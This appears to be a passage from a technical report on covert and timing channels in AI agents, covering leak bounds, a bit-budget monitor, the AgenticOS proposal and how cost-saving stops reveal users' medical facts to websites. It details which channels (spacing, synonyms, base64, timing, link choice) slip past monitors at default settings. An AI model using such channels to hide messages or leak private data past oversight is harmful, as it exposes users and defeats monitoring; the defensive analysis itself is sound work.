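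*Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* extends the method to services that answer many clients. For each type of request, the mitigator predicts how long the answer will take, using only public information. It holds an early answer until the predicted time, so the observer learns nothing from the delay. If an answer is late, the observer learns something, and the mitigator switches to a longer prediction, for example from 8 to 16 seconds. Because the prediction doubles with each miss, it is long enough for even very slow answers after a few misses.

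A miss initially slows only requests of the same type. Once a type has used up its allowance of l misses, further misses on it bring a penalty based on the misses of all types together. For M requests of R types, with a longest running time of T, the timing can leak at most:

log₂(M + 1) × [(R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1] bits

The formula gives a bound of about 750 bits for 100,000 requests in a test on web pages with seven request types, an allowance of five misses and a limit of 300 seconds. Zhang, Askarov and Myers report a bound below 850 bits and about 30% more latency. Using two request types instead of seven lowers the calculated bound to about 250 bits, but nearly tripled latency in the test.

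A bound of 850 bits over 100,000 requests averages less than 0.01 bits per request, far below the 0.34 bits per probe estimated for SNOOP's timing channel. The bound is much weaker for a short run. With the same settings, 20 requests could leak up to about 200 bits, or about 40 bits if there is only one request type, and one bit is enough to reveal a diagnosis. The actual leak may be far smaller, but the bound guarantees little privacy for a short task such as a single hotel search.

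An agent's timing is also harder to predict than a web server's, because the model's reasoning varies widely in length. An attacker could exploit this with a decoy problem. If solving it takes 70 seconds, a prediction that started at 8 seconds would double four times, to 128 seconds, and later steps of that type would have to wait that long too. The web experiment didn't test this.

### A budget for leaked information

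Metere's monitor also limits how much information an agent can send to each recipient. Its capacity ledger gives each recipient an allowance in bits, which refills at a fixed rate. A scanner estimates how much hidden data a message could carry and subtracts that amount from the recipient's allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

For example, each character of base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, can carry six bits, so a 200-character string counts as 1,200 bits. If the allowance refills at 100 bits an hour, the agent needs 12 hours to accumulate enough for one such string. The estimate is deliberately high, so a legitimate attachment can also use up the allowance.

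With every protection on, the monitor removed all measurable information from the 11 text and timing channels in Metere's benchmark. With the default settings, it removed 60.2% on average, and spacing, punctuation, choice of synonyms and base64 strings still carried their full payload, although the monitor flagged them. Each result comes from 20 trials with encoders that Metere wrote, so the tests show complete removal only for those encoders. Metere works for Enclawed, LLC, and the monitor includes a licence check, which suggests a commercial product, so independent tests would be more convincing.

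None of the tests involved an agent choosing among web links. A request for the patients' page contains no suspicious text, so the scanner would probably count few or no bits for it. An operator could adapt the ledger to count log₂ k bits for every choice among k links. With four links per page and a limit of eight bits a day for each site, the agent could make four choices a day on each site. That would cut short most SNOOP attacks, which needed about six probes per question, but it would still allow the one choice that reveals a hospital visit. Metere acknowledges that at least one bit can always leak through the agent's decision to send a message or stay silent.

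### AgenticOS

In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose building similar limits into an operating system for agents. A trusted layer would group outside requests into fixed time windows, and a gateway would pad outputs to blocks of a fixed size. In sensitive settings, outputs would also have to follow a template, which leaves an agent less freedom to signal through its wording. Rate limits would restrict any remaining signalling.

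Zhao and colleagues call AgenticOS a conceptual architecture and report no implementation or measurements. They don't expect to eliminate covert channels, and they warn that time windows may increase delays. Some information would also still leak through the windows. If requests arrive at random moments within one-minute windows, a private fact that delays a request by two seconds moves it into the next window about once in 30 times. An observer could detect this difference by averaging over many runs.

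### How saving resources reveals private data

Hiding an agent's behaviour usually adds work that the task doesn't need, and cost control tries to remove such work. None of these sources measures this conflict, so the costs and remedies below are inferences from how the defences operate.

| Way of saving | What a website can see | How to hide it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop once the answer is clear | How many pages the agent needed, and when it stopped | Load the same number of pages on the same schedule | Unneeded downloads and possibly a longer wait |
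| Reuse a stored page | No request where a new visitor would make one | Request the page again anyway | A repeated download |
| Skip irrelevant links | Which links were relevant | Download all links within a fixed limit | Several times as many requests |
| Stop when the budget runs out | A run that ends early after using more tokens | Set aside enough for a fixed number of requests | Money that the agent may not need |

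The last case can leak even if the budget is the same for everyone. The example agent starts with 5,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 per turn, so a cap of 200,000 input tokens allows 16 model calls. If a user's medical notes add 3,000 tokens to every call, the same cap allows only 13. A site that receives one request per call can therefore distinguish the two users by counting requests, and an attacker could plant padding to make sure the agent reaches its cap.

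To prevent this, the operator can fix the number of calls and set the budget high enough for the longest private context. At 13 calls, both users would look the same, but the user without medical notes would lose three calls. At 16 calls, the cap would have to rise to 248,000 tokens.

Defences that hide behaviour can also give an attacker new ways to waste resources. A page with 5,000 links would make SOR download all of them unless there is a limit. If the limit is 20, the software must choose the links by a rule that doesn't depend on the user, such as taking the first 20 on the page. If the agent needs the page behind the 21st link, it must either do without it or request it in a mixed batch, which reveals more.

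### A run that stops early

Suppose the hotel spreads its cancellation terms over eight pages. Every user's agent loads the pages in the same order, one every 15 seconds. Page two exempts hospital patients. If the trip is for treatment, the exemption settles the question and the agent stops after two pages. Otherwise it reads all eight.

| | Trip for treatment | Any other trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stops when it has the answer | 2 requests, last one at 30 seconds | 8 requests, last one at 120 seconds |
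| Fixed time for the answer only | 2 requests, last one at 30 seconds | 8 requests, last one at 120 seconds |
| Fixed schedule for all requests | 8 requests, last one at 120 seconds | 8 requests, last one at 120 seconds |

If one guest in 20 travels for treatment, the stopping point reveals only about 0.29 bits on average. But the leak is serious for the patient, because the hotel can be certain that a guest whose run ends after page two is travelling for treatment. If 10% of the other guests' agents also stop there, perhaps because the user cancelled the task, the probability that such a run belongs to a patient falls from 100% to about 34%.

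The hotel sees requests but not answers, so delaying the answer until the two-minute mark doesn't help against it. The delay could help against someone who watches only the connection between the user and a remote agent. To hide the condition from the hotel, the harness must also send the remaining six requests on schedule.

These requests needn't use any model tokens, because ordinary code can load the pages and discard them. Only one run in 20 needs the six extra pages, so runs load an average of 0.3 extra pages. If the model read them too, the six extra calls would use 57,000 input tokens and cost about 23 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's list price without caching. The user can get the answer after 30 seconds while the requests continue in the background, as long as nobody who sees the answer arrive can also see the requests.

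A fixed stopping time requires more unneeded page loads if most runs finish early. If 19 runs in 20 stopped after page two, hiding which run continued would take an average of 5.7 extra pages per run. A fixed stopping time is also hard to choose for open-ended research, where one question may need three pages and another 200. A compromise is to let runs end only after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pages, with the agent loading extra pages to reach the next allowed count. For runs that need up to 16 pages, the count then reveals at most log₂ 5 bits (about 2.3) instead of 4 bits, and every run loads fewer than twice the pages it needs.

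An operator may want to save money by using these protections only some of the time, but the decision has to depend on information that is safe for the observer to know, such as the website or the kind of agent. If the agent sends extra requests only when the calendar mentions a hospital, the extra requests reveal the hospital visit. A travel-booking agent could load every page of a hotel's terms for all its users, whether or not their tasks are sensitive.
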